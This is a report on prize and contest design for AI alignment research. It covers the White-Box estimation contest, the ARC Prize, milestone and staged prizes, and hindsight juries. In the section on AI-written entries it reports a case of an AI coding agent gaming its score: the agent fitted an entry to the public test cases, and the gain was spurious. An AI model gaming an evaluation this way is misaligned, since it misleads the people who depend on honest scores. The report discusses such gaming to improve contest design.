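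The contest also produced theorems. One entrant, ely2sh, proved that in infinitely wide networks of any depth, unions of perpendicular sets work best when the sets are spread out in this way. Another, Kellen Heraty, showed that under a similar idealisation no other fixed collection of up to 66,048 directions, with non-negative weights, could do more than about 0.023 per cent better on a standard measure of error. Results like these can save others from searching for a better collection. Heraty proved the theorem after submitting the entry, so it didn't help the score.

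Even some of the number-tuning raised a theoretical question. One entrant found that multiplying the answer from a simple calculation by about 0.992 cut the squared error by a factor of three. A later entrant independently found almost the same number, but nobody has worked out where it comes from.

### How far calculation could go

To find the best score a calculation could get, an entrant called trim_qewas replaced approximate quantities inside the program with their true values and measured the improvement. With the true means and covariances at every layer, a calculation would have scored about 0.55 in the table's units, better than any published entry in the census. Adding each neuron's true lopsidedness and frequency of extreme values would have lowered the score to about 0.08.

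In a later blog post, jamesrahenry concluded from this that formulas couldn't have won Phase 1, because even the more complete version would barely have tied for second place. But that ranking included scores that the organisers later removed. The more complete version would have beaten the leading score left on the public board, which was 0.18. That version isn't a working method, because no entrant can know the true values in advance, but its result suggests that better approximations could still make calculation competitive.

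### What the leaders kept to themselves

The census covers only methods that people chose to reveal, so it omits most of the best entries, which were never published. One write-up reports that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than its author's own, and that almost none of those 864 were documented. *A technique census of Phase 1* gave one entrant's interpretation of this in its first version, posted on 13 August: "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing".

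The entry now at the top of the public Phase 1 board is also unpublished. Its error was about a fifth of that achieved by the best collections of evenly spread directions. Heraty's bound rules out an error that low for any fixed collection of that size, so the entry's author may have adapted the directions or their weights to each network. If so, other entrants can't yet learn from what may be the most valuable idea in Phase 1.

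Unlike rival entrants, the center can read the leaders' programs, because each submission is code. Entrants can also email it a write-up privately. AIcrowd says the organisers will publish a report classifying the methods after the contest. The secrecy that worried Delaney may therefore last only a few months, though entrants still have to rediscover each other's ideas in the meantime.

### Pressure on the scoring system

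Some entrants spent much of their effort on the scoring system. According to jamesrahenry, some made hundreds of submissions while tuning their programs to the 50 networks behind the public scores. Another participant calculated that only about one in 500 random selections of 50 networks would be easier than this one. A program that suited these networks could therefore do worse on typical ones.

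The organisers had planned for this. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* says that prize rankings depend only on a private test with newly generated networks. The organisers can generate as many networks as they need, so they can keep a fresh test in reserve more easily than someone who has to write thousands of questions about sycophancy.

Counting the computation that entries used proved harder. The center warned at the start that entrants could cheat the counting software, and made them responsible for ensuring that their programs didn't. One entrant found and reported an error that caused some computation to be undercounted, and said it invalidated their own best public score. When the organisers recalculated the public board in August, they removed two extraordinary scores that no published method could explain. The census doesn't give a reason for the removals, so we shouldn't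 assume that either entrant cheated.

For Phase 2, the organisers required entrants to do all their calculations through the counting software. They also cut the daily limit per team from 50 submissions to 10 and added automated checks, with a person reviewing cases that remain unclear. Although the goal can be stated in a line of mathematics, the organisers still had to do a lot of work to make the contest fair.

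### A new shape for Phase 2

The organisers also changed the networks for Phase 2, giving each 16 layers of 1,024 neurons instead of 32 layers of 256. The budget rises in proportion, so it still allows about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd said the aim was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive while keeping enough layers for depth to be a challenge.

The change seems to have worked. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a cumulant-based program that was in about tenth place when its author published it in September. 504aldo measured it scoring more than 200 times better than pure sampling on the new networks.

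The author recorded the score of each version, which shows what the contest rewarded. The errors and scores below are in units of $10^{-8}$.

| Version | Mean squared error | Share of budget used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' example | 393 | 2% (counted as 10%) | 39.3 |
| After the main gains in accuracy | 2.08 | 51% | 1.06 |
| September version | 2.13 | 25% | 0.54 |

Moving from the example to the second version required better mathematics. For instance, the author found that he or she could approximate a computationally demanding part of the fourth cumulant with a single number per layer, using quantities the program already had. Accuracy then stopped improving, and the score halved again only because the author found ways to do nearly the same calculation with less computation, largely by compressing older information and multiplying matrices more efficiently.

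Some of this later work could be useful if the center wants to analyse large networks. But it is close to the performance optimisation that the contribution judges said they valued less, and an entrant who wanted the top score had good reason to keep doing it.

504aldo concluded that the program wouldn't catch the leaders and decided to publish it. The post included the code and 25 failed ideas, each with a measurement and an explanation. A reader later reported 13 identical submissions under other people's accounts. Another said the post had helped them get unstuck, and 504aldo noticed that someone had made the method even more efficient.

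Sharing the work clearly helped other entrants, but someone with a real chance at $50,000 would have risked losing it by doing so. The leaders had still published nothing when 504aldo wrote the post, so the author could only guess at what they were doing.

### Entries written by AI

The center encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, because it was interested in having a part of its research with a score that AI agents could try to improve. It wasn't sure whether it could learn general lessons from entries written mainly by AI, but thought the experiment was worthwhile. Anyone competing for the contribution prize has to disclose how they used language models and which explanations they haven't checked.

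Many entrants took up the offer. A language model wrote every line of 504aldo's program, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to keep. *Phase 1 write-up*, which describes an attempt to stabilise cumulant propagation in 32-layer networks, says that Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents under human direction. Andrei Bulzan, who submitted an 82-page report, said he hadn't touched a line of code in his editor throughout the competition. He suggested using the contest as a standing test for new AI models.

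AI agents could also go wrong in ways that the score didn't reveal. One entrant saw a sudden improvement and asked a second model to investigate, which found that the first model had fitted the program to the public test cases. Another entrant, keenanpepper, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, built an entry around a learned component that used 61 per cent of the computation. Removing the component later barely changed the predictions.

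The center's doubt about learning from AI-written entries also applies to 504aldo's shortcut for the fourth cumulant. The shortcut greatly improved the program, but nobody knows why a single number per layer is enough. A language model generated an explanation, which 504aldo labelled as unvalidated. It is still unclear whether the shortcut reflects a general fact about random networks or works only for networks of this shape.

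This makes the contest a weak test of whether scored prizes take researchers away from harder problems. If agents do most of the experiments, an entrant may give up fewer hours of other research. Known entrants include a security engineer, but there is no public record of how many alignment theorists took part or what work they set aside.

### Whether the score pulled effort off target

In Phase 1, the scoring seems to have led entrants away from the sponsor's purpose. The center wanted an alternative to running networks on large numbers of inputs, but many entrants worked on better ways to run them. The contest also scored estimates of a network's average output, while the center ultimately cares about behaviour that may be very rare. Suppose a network behaves badly on one input in a million. Someone who tries 65,000 random inputs has about a 94 per cent chance of missing the bad behaviour,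 but could still estimate the average well enough to win.

The center's theoretical work suggests that mechanistic methods have an even larger advantage over sampling for rare outputs than for averages. Rare outputs might therefore have suited the contest's purpose better. But the organisers get their reference answers by sampling, and extremely rare events are hard for anyone to sample, so they would have trouble marking the entries.

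However, the center had said from the start that it wanted to use the best-performing methods. One of its researchers wrote that good algorithms for random networks probably exist, but that if they don't, the center would like to find out sooner and give up on the project. By that standard, Phase 1 was useful because it showed how far existing mechanistic methods were behind on deep networks. The center might not have learned this if experts had judged only the mechanistic ideas.

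Sampling's advantage is limited to particular conditions, though. In a follow-up experiment, jamesrahenry compared a simple mechanistic calculation with plain sampling, limiting both to about as much computing as 500 runs. On networks with Phase 1's dimensions, they were almost equally accurate. Sampling won the contest partly because the budget was much larger, which allowed more sampling runs, while the simple calculation couldn't use the extra computing. The scoring rule also gave no extra credit for using less than a tenth of the budget, although this calculation needed less than a hundredth.

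In the same experiment, calculation did better in wider networks and worse in deeper ones. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower, which tied the score more closely to the research they wanted but made Phase 2 less useful as a test of whether mechanistic methods beat sampling in general. A win for cumulant propagation in Phase 2 would mostly confirm that it works on networks chosen to suit it. Such a win could still be valuable if the winning method also handles depth better than earlier ones.

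As of early October 2026, the organisers were still running the private tests for Phase 1 and had not announced the winners of either phase, so we don't yet know whether the top score and the contribution prize went to the same work. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October and write-ups until 24 October, and winners are due on 15 November. If one entry wins both prizes, that would be only modest evidence that the score reflects what the center values, because the contribution judges plan to start by reading about the highest-scoring entries.

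## Prize designs that reward partial and conceptual progress

The White-Box organisers offered a judged award alongside their score prizes and redesigned the contest between phases. Other sponsors have run or proposed prizes that differ in what they pay for, when they pay and what winners have to reveal.

### Separate prizes for scores and ideas

A two-track prize pays some winners for their scores and others for their ideas. It mainly affects which approach entrants choose, because an unfamiliar method can win money even if a well-tuned rival scores higher. The ARC Prize has worked this way since 2024, though it aims to advance artificial general intelligence, not safety.

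In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, each puzzle showed a few pairs of coloured grids. A program had to infer the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle follows a different rule, so entrants shouldn't be able to prepare for any particular one. The 2025 round attracted 1,455 teams and 90 papers. The table shows some of the winners that ARC Prize lists, with their results on that year's puzzles.

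| Award in 2025 | Winner | Prize | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | NVARC | $25,000 | 24.0% |
| Third-best score | MindsAI | $5,000 | 12.6% |
| Fourth-best score | Lonnie | $5,000 | 6.7% |
| Best paper | Tiny Recursive Model | $50,000 | About 8% |
| Third-best paper | CompressARC | $5,000 | About 4% |

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, while large language models have billions. It starts with a rough answer and a separate set of numbers that serve as working notes. A small network revises the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the earlier notes, then uses the result to revise the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times, so it has many chances to correct a mistake.

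NVARC, the top-scoring team, started from the program that had won in 2024, which trains itself further on each puzzle's examples before answering. The team generated a lot of artificial training data and added components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, which won the other track. Chollet and colleagues thought that engineering was now the main obstacle to solving the remaining puzzles, but that solving them efficiently would take new ideas.

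Judged on score alone, the Tiny Recursive Model would have come about fourth with 8 per cent, winning $5,000, and CompressARC would have won nothing. In both 2024 and 2025, the team that won the score prize also submitted a paper, but the judges did not place that paper in the top three.

In the 2024 round, ARC Prize (2024) gave $25,000 to the ARChitects team, which scored 53.5 per cent on an easier set of puzzles. It gave the $50,000 paper prize to work on combining programs that solve the puzzle with direct prediction of the answer. Each method tends to solve puzzles that the other can't. In the next round, the number of papers rose from 47 to 90, while the number of teams barely changed.

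We can't tell how many of those papers the prize money induced. The paper track also doesn't help with topic selection, because a paper has to help people understand how to do well on the puzzles. A paper prize attached to a safety benchmark would have the same limit.

ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had shifted their priorities in 2024 to work on the contest's puzzles. ARC Prize welcomed the shift because it wanted more people to work on them. A safety sponsor would have to ask what the startups had been working on before.

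The 2026 round offers $2 million across the 2025 puzzles, a newer benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, and papers. Papers are due on 8 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

### How good the judges have to be

In the earlier example, a sponsor offered $1,000,000 for the top score on a safety benchmark, and an entrant chose to tune a known method. Suppose the sponsor moves $400,000 of that to a judged award for the best idea. The tuned method still has a 10 per cent chance of getting the top score, and the new approach still has a 2 per cent chance. For the judged award, the chances are 1 per cent for the tuned method and 15 per cent for the new approach.

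| Choice | Expected winnings from the $600,000 score prize | Expected winnings from the $400,000 judged award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune a known method | $60,000 | $4,000 | $64,000 |
| Try a new approach | $12,000 | $60,000 | $72,000 |

The entrant now tries the new approach. With the values assumed earlier, this raises the expected benefit to society from $20,000 to $400,000, and the sponsor offers no more prize money than before.

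But the entrant gains only $8,000 by switching. If the new approach's chance of winning the judged award falls below 13 per cent, tuning pays better again. Tuning also pays better if entrants learn to present ordinary methods as new ideas and so raise their chance of the judged award from 1 per cent to more than 3 per cent. Judges therefore have to recognise good ideas and reject ordinary methods presented as new.

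A larger judged award leaves more room for error. If the sponsor moves $J$ dollars, the entrant prefers the new approach when its chance of the judged award is more than

$$0.01 + 0.08 \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000 - J}{J}.$$

The White-Box contest set aside a fifth of its main prizes for algorithmic contributions. If the sponsor in this example set aside the same share, a new approach would need a 33 per cent chance of impressing the judges. The ARC Prize's 2025 winners received $87,500 for papers and $50,000 for scores. If the sponsor divided the purse in those proportions, a 6 per cent chance would be enough.

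One award can attract only a limited number of entrants, though. If eight equally good entrants compete for the $400,000, each has at most a 12.5 per cent chance of winning, which is below the 13 per cent they need. The sponsor would have to offer more money to keep all eight working on new approaches.

### Milestones and news about rivals

A theorist may give up long before a distant prize pays out. Milestone prizes could make entrants more willing to choose a long project. Awarding one also lets everyone know that somebody has made progress, which can help or hurt.

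*Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors who must complete two steps in order. Nobody knows whether the first step is possible. If one competitor completes it, the other learns that the goal is achievable, but also that they are behind.

Silence is informative too. If the second step takes much longer than the first, a competitor's belief that the first step is possible after time $t$ without a success is roughly

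$$p_t = \frac{p_0\,e^{-k\lambda t}}{p_0\,e^{-k\lambda t} + 1 - p_0},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting belief, $\lambda$ is the rate at which one person would succeed if the step were possible, and $k$ is the number of competitors whose results this person can see. Suppose both start at 50 per cent, and a possible step would take each of them a year on average. After a year of failure, someone who knows only their own results thinks there is a 27 per cent chance that the step is possible. With a live leaderboard, they know that their rival has failed as well, and their estimate falls to 12 per cent. They may then abandon a problem that is only hard.

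News of a success can also make the other competitor quit. If work costs $100,000 a year, the first step takes an average of one year and the second takes two, the leader will continue for a final prize of at least $200,000. In the model, the competitor still on the first step needs at least $400,000 to continue, ignoring interest.

Bimpikis and colleagues compare a live leaderboard with a single final prize and no news of partial progress. If expected spending is the same and the final prize is large enough to keep both competitors working, someone is more likely to finish without the leaderboard, but when someone does finish, they finish sooner on average with it. A compromise does better than the leaderboard. The sponsor withholds news of partial progress until a set date, then announces it and pays anyone who has completed the first of two steps. If the second step is much longer than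 the first, this also does better than the single final prize.

This design would suit a theoretical problem with a recognisable halfway point, such as a theorem that a larger method depends on. The model assumes that completing the first step makes the second possible, but in alignment, people may disagree about whether a result is a step towards anything.

Some problems need a single breakthrough, so there is no partial progress to reward. For contests of this kind, *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) finds that hiding successes can help if the sponsor also shares the prize among people who succeed, but not if the first person to succeed takes the whole prize.

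Some empirical evidence supports mixing early and final payments. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) fits a model to 57 Kaggle competitions and estimates what would have happened under other prize rules. The table compares three rules with the usual prize for the final ranking.

| Rule | Change in submissions, tailored to each contest | Change in submissions, same settings for every contest |
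|---|---|---|
| Leaders at the halfway point and the end share the money | +13% | +13% |
| First to pass a milestone score takes everything | +31% | −85% |
| Part for passing a milestone, the rest for the final leader | +37% | +8% |

Milestones are useful if the sponsor knows roughly how hard the problem is. Otherwise, someone may pass an easy milestone on the first day and take all the money, or everyone may ignore one that looks impossible. Splitting the money between a milestone and the final ranking is safer, because entrants always have something left to compete for.

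Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised experiment with student teams at two universities. Some teams competed for one final prize, while others competed for 30 per cent of the money at a milestone and 70 per cent at the end. Teams with the milestone prize produced better results.

However, they measured scores and the number of submissions. If the extra submissions were small adjustments to known methods, critics of scored prizes wouldn't count them as an improvement. The best rule in the table raised the top score by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

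The ARC Prize added two early payments to its ARC-AGI-3 contest, in which programs must learn unfamiliar video games without instructions. It calls them milestone prizes but pays whoever is leading on a fixed date. It divided the first $37,500 among the three teams leading at the end of June (ARC Prize, 2026). The first-place team, Tufa Labs, had a language model write and run code to explore each game. The team found that hand-built tools made the model play worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to use images.

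The next two teams started from the same official template, and both gave a language model pictures of the game and asked it to choose a move. The third-placed team also built a system for comparing possible moves but switched it off for its best run. A payment after three months may therefore go to people who adapt a standard program quickly. The second milestone closed on 30 September, and the final results in December may show whether early payments led to more original methods.

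### Paying in stages

Sponsors can also pay entrants while they work. Challenge Works is doing this with the Longitude Prize on ALS, a contest to find new drug targets for a progressive, incurable disease of the nervous system. UK Fundraising's *Longitude Prize on ALS awards £2 million to 20 teams* gives the schedule.

| Stage | Teams | Payment to each team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First awards | 20 | £100,000 | £2 million |
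| 2027 | 10 | £200,000 | £2 million |
| 2028 | 5 | £500,000 | £2.5 million |
| Early 2031 | 1 | £1 million | £1 million |

The organisers will have paid out £6.5 million of the £7.5 million before they name a winner. If all 20 teams have equal chances, each can expect £375,000 on average, of which £50,000 comes from the final prize. A team can therefore attempt work that takes years without having to fund all of it itself. The teams also get access to a large set of patients' genetic data, which most of them could not have collected alone.

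Theory gives some support to such designs. *Designing dynamic research contests* (2020) models contests in which entrants can see their own progress but the sponsor can't. In Lemus and Marshall's summary, the best rule pays every entrant a little while the contest continues and gives a prize to the first to reveal a success.

A staged contest loses one of the main advantages of a prize, because the organisers have to pick 20 promising teams before anyone has succeeded. It also puts pressure on teams to have something to show in 2027, when half of them will be eliminated. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment, the threat of being stopped halfway discouraged exploration less when participants would be paid if they were stopped. A safety contest could likewise give eliminated theorists a few months' pay.

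For alignment, the main attraction is that a panel could pay for a promising line of thought long before anyone could test it. We don't know whether teams do better work this way than with ordinary grants, and we can't learn this from the ALS contest because it has no comparison group.

### Paying only for published work

Scored contests give leaders a reason to keep their methods secret. The ARC Prize tries to prevent this by requiring winners to publish their code. In 2024 MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5 per cent, but chose not to publish and forfeited the $25,000 prize. A startup that expects to earn millions from a method won't reveal it for a prize that size, and ARC Prize admitted that its rule didn't suit well-funded startups.

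The stricter 2026 rules require teams to publish before they receive their official score on the private test, so they can't use the score to judge how valuable their work is before deciding whether to publish. This closes a loophole, but may drive away teams that think their work is valuable.

Other entrants have used what the winners published. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes Case and Danger's puzzle solver, which contains no neural network and solved about 13 per cent of the public test puzzles. They combined it with NVARC's published program and reached 31.5 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. They could spend their time on an unusual idea because they didn't have to rebuild the previous winner's program.

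Publishing methods early can also reduce the variety of approaches in a field. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that people explored less after seeing a moderately good answer, and ARC Prize tells newcomers that the quickest way to start is to copy a template or an earlier winner. A sponsor who wants both sharing and variety could release each round's methods only when the round ends.

Delaney proposes intermediate prizes for people who share partial results and promising failures. This is only a proposal, though the Alignment Research Center's community awards are close to it. If five teams would each have spent two weeks on the same bad idea, a clear report of why it fails saves up to ten weeks of work. But ideas that fail are easy to produce, so the sponsor would need someone to judge whether anyone else was likely to have tried them.

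These rules reduce the duplicated work and secrecy that make contests wasteful. They do little about topic selection or displacement.

### Builders and breakers

In a forum discussion about offering a prize for solving alignment, one person proposed a tournament with three roles. A "builder" describes a way to make a safe AI system, a "breaker" tries to show that it would fail, and a judge moderates. After several exchanges, each judge ranks the builders against each other and the breakers against each other, and the organisers combine the judges' rankings. The proposer preferred written, anonymous exchanges, so that judges would find it easier to be impartial and newcomers wouldn't have to fear failing in public.

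This tournament has so far only been proposed. It would mainly help with topic selection, because the sponsor wouldn't need a benchmark or even a precise goal. Judges would only have to decide whether a proposal survived its critic better than the others did, not whether it solves alignment. The work would also be easier to spread around, since participants could judge as well as compete.

A sponsor could pay both for proposals and for counterexamples to them. Counterexamples suit prizes unusually well because they are often conceptual and quick to check. The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest is the closest anyone has come to this design. It paid for many proposals but offered no prizes for criticism, and the Alignment Research Center's own researchers looked for the counterexamples. Negative results were eligible for the center's matrix completion prize, and Snyder's impossibility proof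 won one of the AI Alignment Awards.

A tournament could still reward the wrong skills. Builders might write vague proposals because nobody can refute them, and breakers might win by sounding confident. Judges could require builders to say what their system would do in a particular case, such as when someone has tampered with its cameras. They could also let builders answer each objection, and pay breakers only for objections that still hold after the reply. Even then, a tournament only ranks proposals against each other, so the best one might be hopeless, and the sponsor should be free to withhold the prize.

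### A new test for every round

A sponsor may need to replace a prize's test to keep the scores valid, as the ARC Prize did. In 2024 its private test had only 100 puzzles, unchanged since 2019, and had received roughly 10,000 submissions. Entrants in 2020 had together solved 49 per cent of the puzzles with variants of brute-force search. The organisers wrote harder puzzles for 2025 and checked that at least two members of the public could solve each one.

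For 2026 the ARC Prize organisers moved to video games and changed the scoring. The score for each level is now the square of the ratio of human actions to program actions, so a program that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent rather than 10 (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). This makes trying everything a poor strategy. Keeping the games secret also matters, because Claude Opus 4.6, using a program that people had written for a familiar game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

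In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Contest entrants still have a problem to solve, because their programs must run without internet access and so can't use such models. But a safety sponsor could spend a year writing a new benchmark and find that commercial models could solve most of it before the contest ended.

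A new test can also be biased against the model used to choose its questions. The obvious way to write a test is to collect questions that the best current model gets wrong, but a different model with the same underlying faults will then look better because the questions weren't picked to catch it. A researcher raised this objection when someone suggested a prize based on TruthfulQA, which had selected questions that GPT-3 tended to fail. An organiser could reduce the problem by using several unrelated models to choose the questions.

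Scores from different tests also aren't comparable, so a sponsor can't easily tell whether the field is improving from one round to the next. If organisers can generate new cases automatically, as in the White-Box contest, they can refresh the test without changing what it measures. Otherwise they might do better to protect the old test for longer, for instance with the Ladder.

### Juries that look back

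A reader replying to Delaney proposed a Rolling Hindsight prize. A jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in a given year, or divide it among several projects. A new jury would judge the same year again in each of the next nine years. The fund would cover ten years this way, making 100 awards and spending $1 billion. Payments would start in year 2, peak at $100 million in year 11 and end in year 20.

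Nobody has tried a prize in which ten annual juries reward past work. In principle, it would handle topic selection better than any other design, because the sponsor doesn't have to name a problem. It would also suit ideas whose value is slow to be recognised. If a theorem's importance became clear only after seven years, the first seven juries would pass over it, but the last three could still reward it.

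Repeated judging would also make the outcome depend less on which panel happened to be chosen. If ten juries decided independently and each had a 30 per cent chance of recognising an important idea, the chance that at least one would do so is 97 per cent. In practice, later juries would know what earlier ones had chosen and might copy them. The Corrigibility Research Fund lets the same work win more than once, but one person makes the decisions and all the awards fall within a year.

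Delayed prizes would pay out too late for many researchers. Delaney likes them partly because the sponsor can invest the money in the meantime, and thinks this could more than double it. The same reader replied that researchers can often invest too. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher would value £2 million next year no more than £1 million now. Investment returns don't help a theorist who has to pay rent before the prize is awarded. That theorist would have to find an investor or an employer willing to share the risk.

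Juries would also reward people whose gambles happened to succeed. Suppose 20 groups each pursue an idea that has a 5 per cent chance of working. One of them would probably win millions, and the others, who made equally good decisions, would get nothing. This may be acceptable if groups know the odds and can bear the loss, but it favours groups with other funding.

### When each design is worth its cost

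A design's value depends on whether it changes what somebody does. In the worked example, one entrant's switch to the new approach is worth $380,000 to society, so a panel that cost $38,000 would pay for itself if it had a one in ten chance of causing that switch. If the critics have overestimated the value of new approaches, or if the entrant would have tried one anyway, the same panel could be a waste of money.

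| Design | Used so far? | Main cost | Worth the cost when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prizes for scores and ideas | Yes | Experts' time, and less money for the top score | Judges can usually tell a new idea from a well-presented old one, and the award is large enough to matter |
| Milestones | Yes | Money for steps that may lead nowhere | The sponsor knows which steps matter and roughly how hard they are |
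| Staged payments | Yes | Payments to teams that don't win | Good teams couldn't afford to enter otherwise, and the sponsor can pick them early |
| Required publication | Yes | Losing teams that value secrecy | Others can build on the work, and its commercial value is small |
| Payment for failed ideas | Mostly a proposal | Sorting useful failures from trivial ones | Several teams are likely to make the same mistake |
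| Builder-and-breaker tournament | Proposal | Time spent on proposals that were never promising | A critic can refute a bad proposal with a specific case |
| New tests each round | Yes | Writing and checking the tests | New cases are cheap, or models are about to outgrow the old ones |
| Repeated hindsight juries | Proposal | A long wait, and money tied up for decades | Researchers trust the fund to last and can pay their way until it rewards them |

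None of these designs controls who enters, so none prevents prizes from drawing researchers away from other work. Staged payments could even increase this displacement, since they let a theorist afford to enter a contest when they would otherwise stay with a harder problem. A sponsor worried about this could ask applicants what they would do without the money, and pay the theorist to continue with the harder problem instead.
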